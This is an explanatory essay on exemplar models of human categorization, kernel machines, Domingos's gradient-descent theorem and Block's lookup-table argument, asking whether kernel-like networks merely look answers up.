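# Exemplar theories of human categorization and the claim that kernel-like systems only look things up

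## Exemplars, kernels and lookup tables

Exemplar theories in cognitive psychology hold that people classify a new thing by its similarity to particular things they remember. On this view, a person recognizes an unfamiliar animal as a dog because it resembles dogs they have met, whether or not it fits any definition of "dog". Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, describe exemplar theory as the most prominent cognitive theory of categorization for more than thirty years.

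Kernel machines, a close relative of these theories in machine learning, classify a new item by adding up its similarities to items in their training data. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a theorem that recasts neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI, as an unusual sort of kernel machine. Some people take this to mean that a trained network merely looks up answers in a disguised store of old examples, and so doesn't think. Exemplar theories cast doubt on that conclusion because they attribute much the same procedure to humans.

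### What people store when they learn a category

To categorize something is to treat it as a thing of some kind. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts* (2018), count many mental acts as categorization, from diagnosing an illness to recognizing a person as one's spouse. They distinguish a category, which is a set of things in the world, such as all dogs, from a concept, which is whatever a person has in mind that picks those things out. Researchers disagree about what a concept contains.

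Psychologists usually study the question with invented categories, so that participants have no prior knowledge of them. One design, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published in 1978, uses sixteen items that vary on four features with two values each. Learners train on nine of the items. Five belong to category A and mostly have the value 1 on each feature; four belong to category B and mostly have the value 0. Learners then classify the other seven items, and their answers are evidence about what they stored. Researchers have used this design at least thirty times, with geometric shapes, cartoon faces, yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships.

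The oldest proposal is that people store a **rule**, a condition that an item must meet to belong to a category. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) gives the example of a sandwich as "food flattened between two pieces of bread". People can apply a rule immediately to things nobody has seen before, and can combine rules to make new ones. In the 1950s Jerome Bruner and his colleagues had people discover rules by picking flash cards and being told whether each one fitted the rule. Later experiments of this kind found that people learn "white and square" more easily than "if white, then square", which they learn more easily than "white if and only if square".

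But everyday categories seldom have such rules. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of *game*. No definition includes Frisbee, professional baseball and roulette while excluding wars and debates. Simple rules also don't explain why people contradict themselves about borderline members when asked the same question twice, or why they reliably rate some members as better examples than others, such as a robin as a better example of a bird than an eagle.

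Still, Goldstone and colleagues are right that rule-based accounts of categorization survived the criticism. In one experiment they recount, Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. People tended to judge it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, yet more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that quarters do not come in that size. When the description was richer, people chose the quarter for both questions. So knowledge of a rule can sometimes override similarity.

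Eleanor Rosch and others proposed in the 1970s that people store a **prototype**, a summary of the category such as its average or most typical member. A new item goes to the category whose prototype it most resembles. The summary can take different forms. If four lizards have tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, a prototype built from the most common values has a 3-inch tail, while one built from averages has a 4-inch tail. With either kind of prototype, categories have fuzzy boundaries and some members are better examples than others, because resemblance comes in degrees.

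In a classic 1968 experiment, Michael Posner and Steven Keele moved each dot in a nine-dot pattern slightly at random to produce distorted versions, and trained people only on these. People then classified the original pattern, which they had never seen, better than new distortions of it. Posner and Keele concluded that people had extracted the prototype. But the result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the original pattern is in the middle of its distortions and so is also similar to many remembered instances at once.

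That alternative reading is the **exemplar** account. An exemplar is a remembered instance of a category, such as one particular dog, and an exemplar model represents a category only by its instances. This preserves information that an average loses. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) describes a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The sphere is more likely to be a watermelon because watermelons vary in size far more than basketballs do, but the average size of each category doesn't include that variation.

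Other evidence for exemplar theories comes from cases where people rely on exemplars even though they would do better to ignore them. Lee Brooks and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed a skin disorder more easily when it looked like a case they had recently seen, even if the resemblance lay in features they knew to be irrelevant. Goldstone and colleagues defend storing whole instances as a sensible policy for learners who do not yet know which features matter, because they can still recover the useful ones later.

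Critics of exemplar models object that nobody could remember every instance, let alone consult them all for each decision. They also object that a learner without **abstraction**, meaning information about the category as a whole, should be unable to generalize. The second objection depends on the assumption that such information must be stored in advance as a summary. A learner could also compute it from the instances when needed, which is how an exemplar model produces the dot-pattern result.

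Prototype and exemplar models are formally similar. Zubek and Kuncheva point out that both compare a new item with a set of reference points and differ only in how many points represent each category, usually one in a prototype model and all of the instances in an exemplar model. Wu and colleagues judge that the older debate between rules and similarity has also largely ended, in favor of hybrid models that can be interpreted as either. Exemplar models are therefore serious accounts of human categorization but not the only ones, and any argument that rests on them is uncertain for the same reason.

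### Kernels and kernel machines

A **kernel** is a function that takes two items and returns a number measuring how similar they are. One common choice, the Gaussian kernel, returns exp(−*d*²/2λ²), where *d* is the distance between the items' features. The result is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as *d* increases. The constant λ, the length scale, sets how fast it falls.

A **kernel machine** is a learned function whose output is a weighted sum of such similarities:

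y = g( Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b )

Here x is the new item, often called the query, and each xᵢ is an item from the training data. K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the two. The weight aᵢ determines how strongly, and in which direction, that training item affects the answer, and it usually depends on the correct answer for the item. The constant b is a starting value that is the same for every query. The optional function g turns the total into the desired kind of output, such as a probability.

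Suppose a machine classifies foods as sandwiches or not, and its training data contains four foods. Each sandwich has a weight of +1, each other food has a weight of −1, and b is 0. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Training item | Weight | Similarity to a grilled cheese | Similarity to a hot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panini | +1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sub | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taco | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
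| Soup | −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the grilled cheese the sum is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.2, and for the hot dog it is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. If g is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the machine gives the grilled cheese a 77 percent chance of being a sandwich and the hot dog 55 percent. Neither food was in the training data. A person who had learned the category from paninis and subs might react in roughly the same way, fairly confident about the grilled cheese and close to undecided about the hot dog.

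Nearly everything depends on the kernel, which determines how similar two items count as being. A kernel that compared foods by temperature would treat the grilled cheese and the soup as similar. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that any two things are similar in endless ways, so "similarity" explains little until someone specifies which features count and how much. In a kernel machine, an engineer may choose the kernel beforehand, or the machine may learn it from data.

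Psychologists' exemplars are what computer scientists call examples or instances, and models in both fields classify a new case by adding up its similarity to them. But the two fields use the mathematics for different ends. Zubek and Kuncheva explain that an engineer fits a classifier to the correct labels and hopes for few mistakes on new items, while a psychologist fits a model to the answers people actually gave, including their mistakes. An exemplar model that predicts which photographs people will missort is therefore evidence about human minds, but a kernel machine that sorts photographs well is not.

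### Lookup tables

A **lookup table** stores answers and returns one only when the input exactly matches a stored entry. An example is a printed list that reads "panini: yes, sub: yes, taco: no, soup: no". It has no answer for a grilled cheese, however similar that is to a panini, because the list contains no measure of similarity.

*Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) gives a small example of a lookup table. The inputs are strings of three binary digits, so the table has eight rows. Each row records how often its string appeared in training with the answer 0 and how often with the answer 1, and the table outputs the more frequent answer. The seven training examples cover only four of the eight strings, so a coin toss decides the output for the other four.

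With realistic inputs, almost every row of a lookup table is empty. Chatterjee considers black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, which a program must sort into low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9). A full table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, but there are only 60,000 training images to fill them. Its answers to new images would be mostly random, so about 50 percent would be correct. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the most similar training image and copies its label, got 97 percent of new images right. It stores the same images as the table would, but it also has a way to measure distance between images.

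A kernel machine appears to differ from a lookup table because it needs no exact match and returns a graded answer for new inputs. But this difference shrinks if the length scale of a Gaussian kernel is tiny. Every similarity except that of an item to itself is then close to 0, so the machine responds to its training items and treats all other inputs alike. The difference also shrinks when lookup tables are combined. A single table cannot generalize, but Chatterjee built networks that could, by wiring many small tables into layers so that each table received only a few binary digits from the layer before. The best of these networks classified 90 percent of new images correctly without any measure of distance.

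### The disputed inference

The reasoning from "kernel-like" to "mindless" runs in four steps:

1. Trained neural networks are approximately kernel machines.
2. Kernel machines memorize their training data and match each new input against it.
3. Matching an input against memory is looking up an answer.
4. Looking up an answer is not thinking.

If all four are true, trained neural networks do not think when they produce their answers.

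Domingos is a source for the first two steps. His theorem supplies step 1, and he writes that a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data" and uses it for prediction through a similarity function. Step 3 draws on how people in machine learning commonly talk. For instance, *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) names lookup tables and nearest-neighbor methods together as the standard examples of memorization. The best-known defense of step 4 comes from the philosopher Block, who argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

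Those who hold that a kernel machine only looks things up accept every step. Their opponents divide over where the reasoning fails.

The argument from precedent assumes steps 1 and 2 and rests on a comparison with people. If exemplar models are right, human categorization also consists of storing instances and matching new cases against them, and human categorization is cognition if anything is. In that case steps 3 and 4 cannot both be true. Which one is false depends on what "looking up" means. If it means retrieval by exact match, step 3 is false, since the sandwich machine gave sensible answers about foods it had no entry for. If it means any use of stored cases to reach an answer, step 3 is true but step 4 is false, because some thinking then consists of looking things up.

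Others hold that the human case does not carry over to trained networks, and they mainly dispute step 1. In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes the weights aᵢ and the constant b for every query. In Domingos's theorem, as he notes, they depend on the query, so a network may count as a kernel machine only in a looser sense than an exemplar model does. This objection weakens the inference from kernels to mindlessness, but it equally weakens the defense of networks that compares them with people. Someone who raises it does not have to take a position on steps 3 and 4.

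## How exemplar models classify a new case

Whether human categorization is a good comparison for trained networks depends on how exemplar models work. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) introduced the **context model**, an exemplar model for items with a few distinct features, such as shape and color. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended it to features that vary by degrees, such as size. Researchers still use his version, the **generalized context model** (GCM).

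### Recalling similar instances

Psychologists call the item to be classified the **probe**. In the context model, a person who sees the probe recalls stored instances that resemble it and answers with the category they remember for those instances. Medin and Smith (1981), in *Strategies and Classification Learning*, give the example of someone who decides that an animal is a rodent because it resembles a rabbit and they think rabbits are rodents. This person doesn't need an idea of a typical rodent. Rabbits are not in fact rodents, but a model of human judgment should reproduce such mistakes.

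Medin and Schaffer describe this as a kind of reasoning by analogy, since the person treats a new case like an old one that resembles it. They argue that a system for learning natural categories needs some ability like this, because a system that learned only rules without exceptions would fail on most of those categories. But they thought a system that ignored the rules it could learn might be needlessly inefficient.

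The context model is named for an assumption about memory. Someone who sees a blue circle and learns its category stores the shape, color, surroundings and category together. The color is part of the context in which they remember the shape, so a red circle reminds them of the original less well than another blue circle would. Surroundings work the same way. Medin and Schaffer suggest that people are more likely to take a strange-looking four-legged animal for a dog if it is walking down the street on a leash than if it is running through the woods.

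The model turns these ideas into a calculation with three steps:

1. Compare the probe with a stored instance on each feature. A match scores 1. A mismatch scores a number *s* between 0 and 1, which is lower the less alike the two values are. Yellow and blue score lower than yellow and orange.
2. Multiply these scores together. The result is the similarity between the probe and that instance.
3. Add up the similarities within each category. The probability that the person chooses a category is its share of the total.

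For two categories, A and B, the last step is

P(A) = S(A) / [S(A) + S(B)]

where S(A) is the sum of the probe's similarities to the stored members of A, and S(B) is the same sum for B.

Medin and Schaffer assume that more similar instances are more likely to come to mind, and they consider the possibility that people go by the first one that does. If a person recalls a single instance, with a chance proportional to its similarity to the probe, and copies its category, then the probability of answering A is A's share of the total similarity, which is exactly what the formula gives. Medin and Schaffer do not suppose that people compare the probe with everything they have stored, so the objection that nobody could do this for each decision does not count against the context model.

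The model allows for people having general knowledge about categories, which others often teach them directly. Medin and Schaffer assume only that this knowledge has no independent effect on how people classify a new case.

### A worked example

One of Medin and Schaffer's examples uses cards that vary in color (red or blue), shape (triangle or circle), size (large or small) and number (one figure or two). They write the first value of each pair as 1 and the second as 0, so 1101 is a card with one small red triangle. A person has learned two cards in category A, 1110 and 1010, and two in category B, 0001 and 1100. The probe is 1101, which the person has not seen.

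Medin and Schaffer give no numbers for this example. The table assumes that every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2.

| Stored card | Category | Differs from the probe in | Similarity, all features | Similarity, color and shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110, two large red triangles | A | size, number | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1010, two large red circles | A | shape, size, number | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 0001, one small blue circle | B | color, shape | 0.04 | 0.04 |
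| 1100, two small red triangles | B | number | 0.2 | 1 |

With all four features, the similarities add up to 0.048 for A and 0.24 for B. The probability of A is therefore 0.048 / 0.288, or 1/6. The person will probably choose B, mainly because the probe is so much like the card with two small red triangles.

Now suppose the person ignores size and number. In the model, paying attention to a feature lowers its *s*, so a difference counts for more, and ignoring the feature raises its *s* to 1, so a difference has no effect. The sums become 1.2 for A and 1.04 for B, and the probability of A rises to about 0.54. The person now slightly favors A instead of B, even though the four memories are the same as before. The red triangles, one in each category, both match the probe perfectly and cancel out. A has the larger sum because its red circle is more like the probe than B's blue circle is.

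Real memories are also likely to have gaps. In Medin and Schaffer's example, the person attends mostly to color and shape, and so doesn't store some of the other details. The person remembers the first card as 111?, where the question mark means they can't recall the number of figures, and the other three as 10?0, 00?1 and 110?. The probe now matches everything the person remembers about the last card, and Medin and Schaffer conclude that B is still the most likely answer. If a missing detail counts as a match, the sums are 0.24 for A and 1.04 for B, and the probability of A is about 0.19.

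Gaps in memory can make two stored items identical. Medin and Smith imagine someone who forgets the first feature of the A item 1010 and the B item 0010, and so stores both as ?010. When this person sees either item again, they are as likely to recall the wrong category as the right one. They have also stored the B item 0001 as 000?. If they see 0000 for the first time, they will probably assign it correctly to B and also believe that they have seen it before. A person can therefore classify new things fairly well from remembered instances without being able to tell which things they have seen before. Medin and Smith stress that the context model does not require a separate memory of each instance.

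### Why similarities are multiplied

Mannequins illustrate why Medin and Schaffer multiply similarity scores instead of adding them. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, including shape, size and clothing, yet nobody concludes that it is one. If people added up points for each resemblance, the mannequin would score highly. Multiplying the scores instead gives a product close to 0, because the score for being alive is close to 0. A feature can therefore be practically necessary for membership even though the model contains no definition of the category.

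Multiplying also means that one close match is worth more than several moderate ones. Suppose that items have four features, and compare two categories with two members each. In the first category, one member differs from the probe on one feature and the other differs on three. The total similarity is *s* + *s*³. In the second, both members differ from the probe on two features, and the total is 2*s*². The number of mismatches is four in each case, but the first total is larger, because

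*s* + *s*³ − 2*s*² = *s*(1 − *s*)²

and the right-hand side is positive whenever *s* is between 0 and 1. With *s* = 0.2, the totals are 0.208 and 0.08.

If similarity were the number of matching features, the two categories would tie. Storing instances would also make no difference, because adding up matches over all the members of a category only requires knowing how many members have each value of each feature, and a summary of the category contains that information. Medin and Smith similarly point out that, for features with two values, an exemplar model that uses average distances makes predictions indistinguishable from those of a prototype model. They conclude that the basic disagreement is about whether features contribute independently, not about exemplars and prototypes as such.

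Another of Medin and Schaffer's examples shows the difference. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. Taking the most common value of each feature gives the prototypes 1111 for A and 0000 for B. The probe 0101 is halfway between them, so a prototype model that gives every feature equal weight predicts that people will be undecided. But 0101 differs from 0001, a member of A, on only one feature, and from every member of B on two. With *s* = 0.3, the context model predicts that people will choose A 61 percent of the time. Medin and Schaffer built their experiments around differences of this kind.

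The same six items can illustrate how the model handles forgetting. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as a rise in *s*, since different values become harder to tell apart as memories fade. Suppose *s* is 0.1 soon after learning and 0.4 some days later. Accuracy on the old item 0011 falls from about 90 percent to about 65. Accuracy on 1000, a new item that resembles category B, starts at about the same level but falls only to 69 percent. The old item loses more because its classification depended heavily on the person's memory of that very item, and the other remembered items now have more influence. The context model produces this faster decline on old items without a prototype. Psychologists had observed the same pattern in people and had taken it as a sign that people store a prototype that outlasts their memories of instances.

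### Distance in a psychological space

Counting mismatches works for triangles and circles but not for things that differ by degrees, such as the lengths of lizards' tails. The GCM therefore treats each item as a point in a **psychological space**, a kind of map on which items that people find similar are close together. Researchers construct the map by multidimensional scaling. They ask people how similar each pair of items is, or record how often people confuse them, and a program arranges the points to fit the data. A set of 100 items requires on the order of 10,000 judgments.

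The idea of such a space is controversial, partly because distance is the same in both directions, whereas people may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A.

The psychologist Roger Shepard used these maps to study generalization, the extent to which people or animals expect what they have learned about one thing to be true of another. In 1987 he proposed a universal law that generalization falls exponentially with distance in psychological space. If it drops to a half at one unit of distance, it drops to a quarter at two units and an eighth at three. Shepard found this pattern in people for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colors, and in pigeons for colors. His scaling method assumed only that similarity decreases with distance, so the exponential pattern was not built into the maps.

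Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain why the law might hold. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to some poisonous kind, which occupies a region of the animal's psychological space, but the animal doesn't know how far the region extends in each direction. A second berry is dangerous if it is in the same region, which is less likely the farther it is from the first.

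For berries that differ in only one respect, such as size, the calculation is short. A region is then a stretch of a line. Among stretches of length *r* that contain the first berry, a fraction 1 − *d*/*r* also contain a second berry at distance *d*, and none do if *d* is greater than *r*. Longer stretches are more likely to contain the first berry, in proportion to their length. Suppose also that the animal knows only the average length of such stretches, μ. The distribution of lengths that assumes the least beyond this is itself exponential. Averaging over all lengths then gives a probability of

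exp(−*d*/μ)

which is exactly Shepard's law. Shepard and Kannappan report that other reasonable assumptions about size give nearly the same curve. If they are right, generalizing by similarity is a sound way to estimate which things belong to the same kind, whether or not the animal does any reasoning to arrive at it.

Most of the early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple items. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested it on 360 photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They combined 214,200 existing similarity ratings with 390,819 new judgments of how likely one animal or plant was to have an invented enzyme if another had it. An exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. For the similarity ratings, it fitted better than a straight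 line in all three sets of photographs. But its fit overlapped substantially with those of a quadratic curve and a more flexible curve, so the data are stronger evidence that generalization falls steeply and then levels off than that it follows the exact exponential formula.

Marjieh and colleagues also found that similarity and generalization are less closely related than the law might suggest. The correlation between the two judgments was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables, so similarity is apparently a weak guide to whether people expect two vegetables to share an enzyme.

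### The generalized context model

The GCM combines Shepard's law with the context model's rule for choosing a category. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out the main steps. With attention and sensitivity included, the model has three formulas. The first gives the distance between the probe *i* and a stored instance *j*:

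d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

Here xᵢₘ is the position of the probe on dimension *m* of the psychological space, and xⱼₘ is the position of the stored instance. The **attention weight** wₘ determines how much a difference on that dimension counts. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

The second formula converts distance into similarity by Shepard's law:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

The **sensitivity parameter** *c* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The third formula is the context model's rule, by which the probability of a category is its share of the total similarity:

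P(A | i) = Σⱼ s(i, j) / Σₖ s(i, k)

The sum on top covers the stored members of A, and the sum below covers the stored members of every category.

Adding up differences in this way gives city-block distance, named for how far someone would walk between two points on a grid of streets. Nosofsky uses it for dimensions that people can easily attend to one at a time. For dimensions that people perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a color, he uses straight-line distance.

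The context model is a special case of the GCM. Suppose that every feature has the value 0 or 1. The difference between two items on a feature is then 0 if they match and 1 if they do not, so the city-block distance between them is the sum of the attention weights of the features on which they differ. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, which means that

s(i, j) = exp(−c Σ wₘ) = Π exp(−c wₘ)

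where both the sum and the product cover only the mismatched features. This is the context model's multiplication rule, and the score for a mismatch on feature *m* is

sₘ = exp(−c wₘ)

Medin and Schaffer used mannequins to justify multiplying similarities across features. The rule also follows if differences add up across features and generalization falls exponentially with their sum. Straight-line distance with exponential decay gives a different rule, because the square root in the distance prevents similarity from being written as a product of one term per feature.

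In the card example, four equal weights of 0.25 and a sensitivity of about 6.4 give every mismatch a score of 0.2. If a person ignores size and number, their weights fall to 0. Because the weights must add up to 1, that attention goes to color and shape, whose weights rise to 0.5 each. If *c* falls to 3.2 at the same time, the probability of A is 0.54, as before. If *c* stays at 6.4, the higher weights lower the score for a mismatch in color or shape to 0.04, and the probability of A is 0.51.

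Attention weights allow people to use the same memories for different purposes. Medin and Schaffer point out that size helps tell dogs from cats, while domesticity doesn't because both are domestic. Someone who discarded what they knew about domesticity would lack it when they later had to tell dogs from wolves. If they had stored both features, they would only need to shift their attention to domesticity. Ignoring a feature during a judgment has the same effect on the calculation as never having stored it, but people can reverse only the former.

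Medin and Smith used this idea to explain the effect of instructions. They told some people to form prototypes and others to look for a rule with exceptions, and could account for the resulting differences in performance by changing only the similarity scores. The context model does not explain how people learn to attend to the right features. Kruschke's ALCOVE, a later network version of the GCM, learns the weights from its errors.

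Researchers often add further parameters, such as an exponent, γ, to which they raise each category's summed similarity before working out its share. For the card with one small red triangle, the totals for A and B are in the ratio 1 to 5, so the probability of A is 1/6. With γ = 2 the ratio becomes 1 to 25, and the probability falls to 1/26. A high γ thus describes someone who nearly always chooses the better-supported category. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) uses this exponent and a guessing rate in a version of the GCM that predicts how often people put each of 120 igneous rocks in each of ten categories. That version has sixteen adjustable parameters, which is few compared with the 1,200 numbers it predicts.

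Stored instances can also explain why an item seems familiar. Nosofsky proposed that people recognize an item by its total similarity to everything they have stored, regardless of category. This total is 0.288 for the card with one small red triangle. It is 1.248 for the stored card with two small red triangles, mostly because that card matches its own stored copy. So a person can be fairly sure both that the first card belongs to B and that they have never seen it. Nosofsky used this rule to explain results that other researchers had taken as evidence that people store a summary as well as instances.

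The similarity function in the GCM is a kernel. Its sensitivity parameter, *c*, has the opposite effect to the length scale of a Gaussian kernel, so raising *c* makes similarity fall faster with distance. In the card example, when all four features have equal weight, the probability that the probe belongs to A simplifies to *s* / (1 + *s*). If *c* is 0, then *s* is 1, all instances count equally, and the probability is one half. As *c* increases, *s* approaches 0 and so does the probability of A, because the most similar card belongs to B.

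At very high sensitivity, the GCM becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier because it divides each category's similarity by the total. Even when every similarity is minute, the closest instance has by far the largest share. The GCM therefore still classifies every new item, unlike a kernel machine with a tiny length scale, which behaves much like a lookup table.

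## The view that a kernel machine only looks things up

Those who say that trained networks only look things up mean it as a criticism, but they describe networks in nearly the same words that exemplar theorists use for people. Their argument combines Domingos's theorem about how networks learn with Block's thought experiment about a machine that can hold a conversation.

### Domingos's theorem

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually train it by **gradient descent**. They start with arbitrary weights and calculate the **loss**, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers to the training examples are. They then change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many times.

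Domingos worked out how this process changes the network's output for a query x. His proof has four steps:

1. A small change in any weight changes the output for x by some amount. The list of these sensitivities, one per weight, is the gradient of the output, ∇y(x).
2. Each training example xᵢ shifts the weights. The shift in a weight is larger the more sensitive the output for xᵢ is to that weight, and the more the loss depends on that output.
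3. The effect of xᵢ on the output for x is therefore proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). To calculate it, multiply the two sensitivities to each weight and add up the results. The total is large if the same weights matter, in the same direction, for both items.
4. Adding up these effects over all the examples and the whole of training gives the total change in the output for x.

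If the changes at each step are infinitely small, the sum over training becomes an integral over training time t, and the result has the form of a kernel machine:

y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

K is the **path kernel**, named for the path that the weights take during training. The constant b is the network's output for x before training. If the loss is squared error, aᵢ is the average amount by which the network's output for xᵢ fell short of the correct one during training, where moments with a larger dot product count more.

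A simple model shows why the two descriptions agree. Suppose a program scores how sandwich-like a food is by adding the weights of the food's features. The possible features are bread, meat, heat and liquid, and their weights start at 0. The training data contains a panini, which has bread, meat and heat, and a soup, which has heat and liquid. The panini should score +1 and the soup −1. In a step of size 0.1, the panini raises the weights for bread, meat and heat by 0.1 each, and the soup lowers those for heat and liquid by 0.1 each. The weights are now 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. A grilled cheese has bread and heat, so it scores 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. The kernel, which counts shared features, gives the same score without using the weights. The grilled cheese shares two features with the panini and one with the soup, so it scores 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

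In this program the dot products stay the same throughout training. In a network with several layers, the sensitivity to one weight depends on the values of the others, so the dot products change as the weights do. That is why the path kernel adds them up over all of training.

The theorem is exact only for infinitely small steps. Domingos argues that it is generally a good approximation in practice, because training works only if the steps are small. He extends it to stochastic gradient descent, which uses only part of the training data at each step, but leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent.

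### What Domingos concludes

Domingos states his conclusion about memory most bluntly in *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, an interview published by his university's Allen School. He says that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and then compare new examples with them. He calls this a very old and simple type of learning from the 1950s and says it is hardly a recipe for solving AI.

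A network has no separate record of each training example. Domingos says its weights are instead a **superposition** of the examples, a sum of their gradients. He compares this to calculating 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 as 3 × 21, where 21 replaces 5, 7 and 9 without changing the result. In the food program, the weights are the panini's features minus the soup's, times 0.1. A program that separately stored a million images of a million pixels each would need terabytes and would have to go through every image for each query. Superposition lets a network use far less storage and process the query once.

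But this is memorization in a weak sense. Unlike the entries in a lookup table, which anyone can read, the numbers 5, 7 and 9 can't be recovered from their sum, 21. Domingos points out that networks often appear to replay whole training examples. This is evidence that some examples survive intact, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do.

Domingos also doubts the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data. In his account, the features a network uses are the gradients of a function its designers chose in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them. This claim goes further than the theorem, because the designers choose the form of the function, but its gradients also depend on the weights, which training changes. The path kernel is therefore partly a product of learning, and the theorem does not establish how much of the resulting measure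 of similarity is new.

Domingos concludes that a network's performance can fall rapidly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, as it does for other kernel methods when items have many features. He uses this to explain why a slight change to a picture of a car can lead a network to label it an ostrich. The explanation is incomplete, because the altered picture is still almost identical to the original, pixel by pixel. It works only if the change moves the picture a long way as measured by gradients, and Domingos doesn't show that it does.

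Domingos makes no claim about whether networks think or understand, and he says his goal was to understand deep learning better, not to criticize it. He also holds that a network's architecture, the way its designers arrange its parts, puts knowledge into the kernel. For example, convolutional networks incorporate the knowledge that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. The path kernel can also treat items that are far apart in the input as similar, such as the peaks of a wave, because a network's gradients can be nearly the same at every peak.

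Domingos compares this built-in knowledge to how people learn by building on what they already know. Without any prior knowledge, he says, a learner can only memorize data. This implies that a network with a well-designed kernel can do more than memorize, so his own summary of the theorem is too strong.

### Block's machine

Block argued against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By this definition, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent. Block described a machine that could do this and argued that it would have no intelligence.

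The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite, because only so many sentences can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

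This machine would pass the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block uses these examples to argue that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior.

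Nobody could build the machine as described. Block estimates that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He fairly replies that a single possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, but this limits what the argument implies about real systems. Real systems can't store a reply to everything, so any that converse well on any topic must produce at least some replies another way.

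Block also denies that his argument would make every machine's intelligence that of its programmers. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, just as people do even if their parents worked hard to produce it. It wouldn't need to think as humans do, since Block holds that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent. The machine in his argument lacks a certain richness of processing. He adds in a note that it would be equally unintelligent if it arose by cosmic accident, without programmers whose replies it could echo, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

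He admits, however, that he cannot say much about what this richness is. His argument therefore leads to a clear conclusion about the string-searching machine but not about systems partway between it and a person, which may include kernel machines.

Block considers whether his machine would count as intelligent if people turned out to work the same way. He is unsure, but allows that "intelligence" may refer to whatever process goes on in humans, in which case he would have to call the machine intelligent. He thinks the idea that people work this way is hardly serious, and says that any issue of a cognitive psychology journal contains evidence against it. By 1981 those journals had also published the context model, in which people do answer from stored cases, though without needing an exact match.

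### Language models as lookup tables

Neither Domingos nor Block concludes that networks are mindless, but a skeptic can combine their arguments. According to the theorem, a network's answer is its untrained output plus a weighted sum over its training examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train largely on text that people wrote. The skeptic infers that any intelligence in a model's answers belongs to those people, as the pun belongs to the programmer, and that mixing their words adds only arithmetic, not thought.

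With some kernels, one can identify which training samples an answer came from. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's theorem, notes that the training samples closest to the input are responsible for a Gaussian kernel machine's response.

This argument has to go beyond Block's, because his programmers wrote each reply for the conversation in which the machine uses it, whereas nobody wrote a kernel machine's answer to a new query. The skeptic must instead rely on Block's claim that elementary processing is not intelligent. Adding up weighted similarities is elementary, but computing the similarities may not be. Calculating the path kernel for a single pair of items requires the gradients for both items at every moment of training. The skeptic can reply that the engineers put the knowledge into the kernel, so the intelligence is theirs. This reply is plausible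 only for the part of the kernel that comes from the architecture, not the part that comes from training.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect Block's machine to language models. They point out that networks can memorize the answers to millions of randomly labeled items, which have no principle to learn. If language models could only reproduce their training data, they write, they would be "Blockheads come to life", after the common nickname for Block's machine. They suggest treating the view that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence refutes it, and argue that the evidence does refute it.

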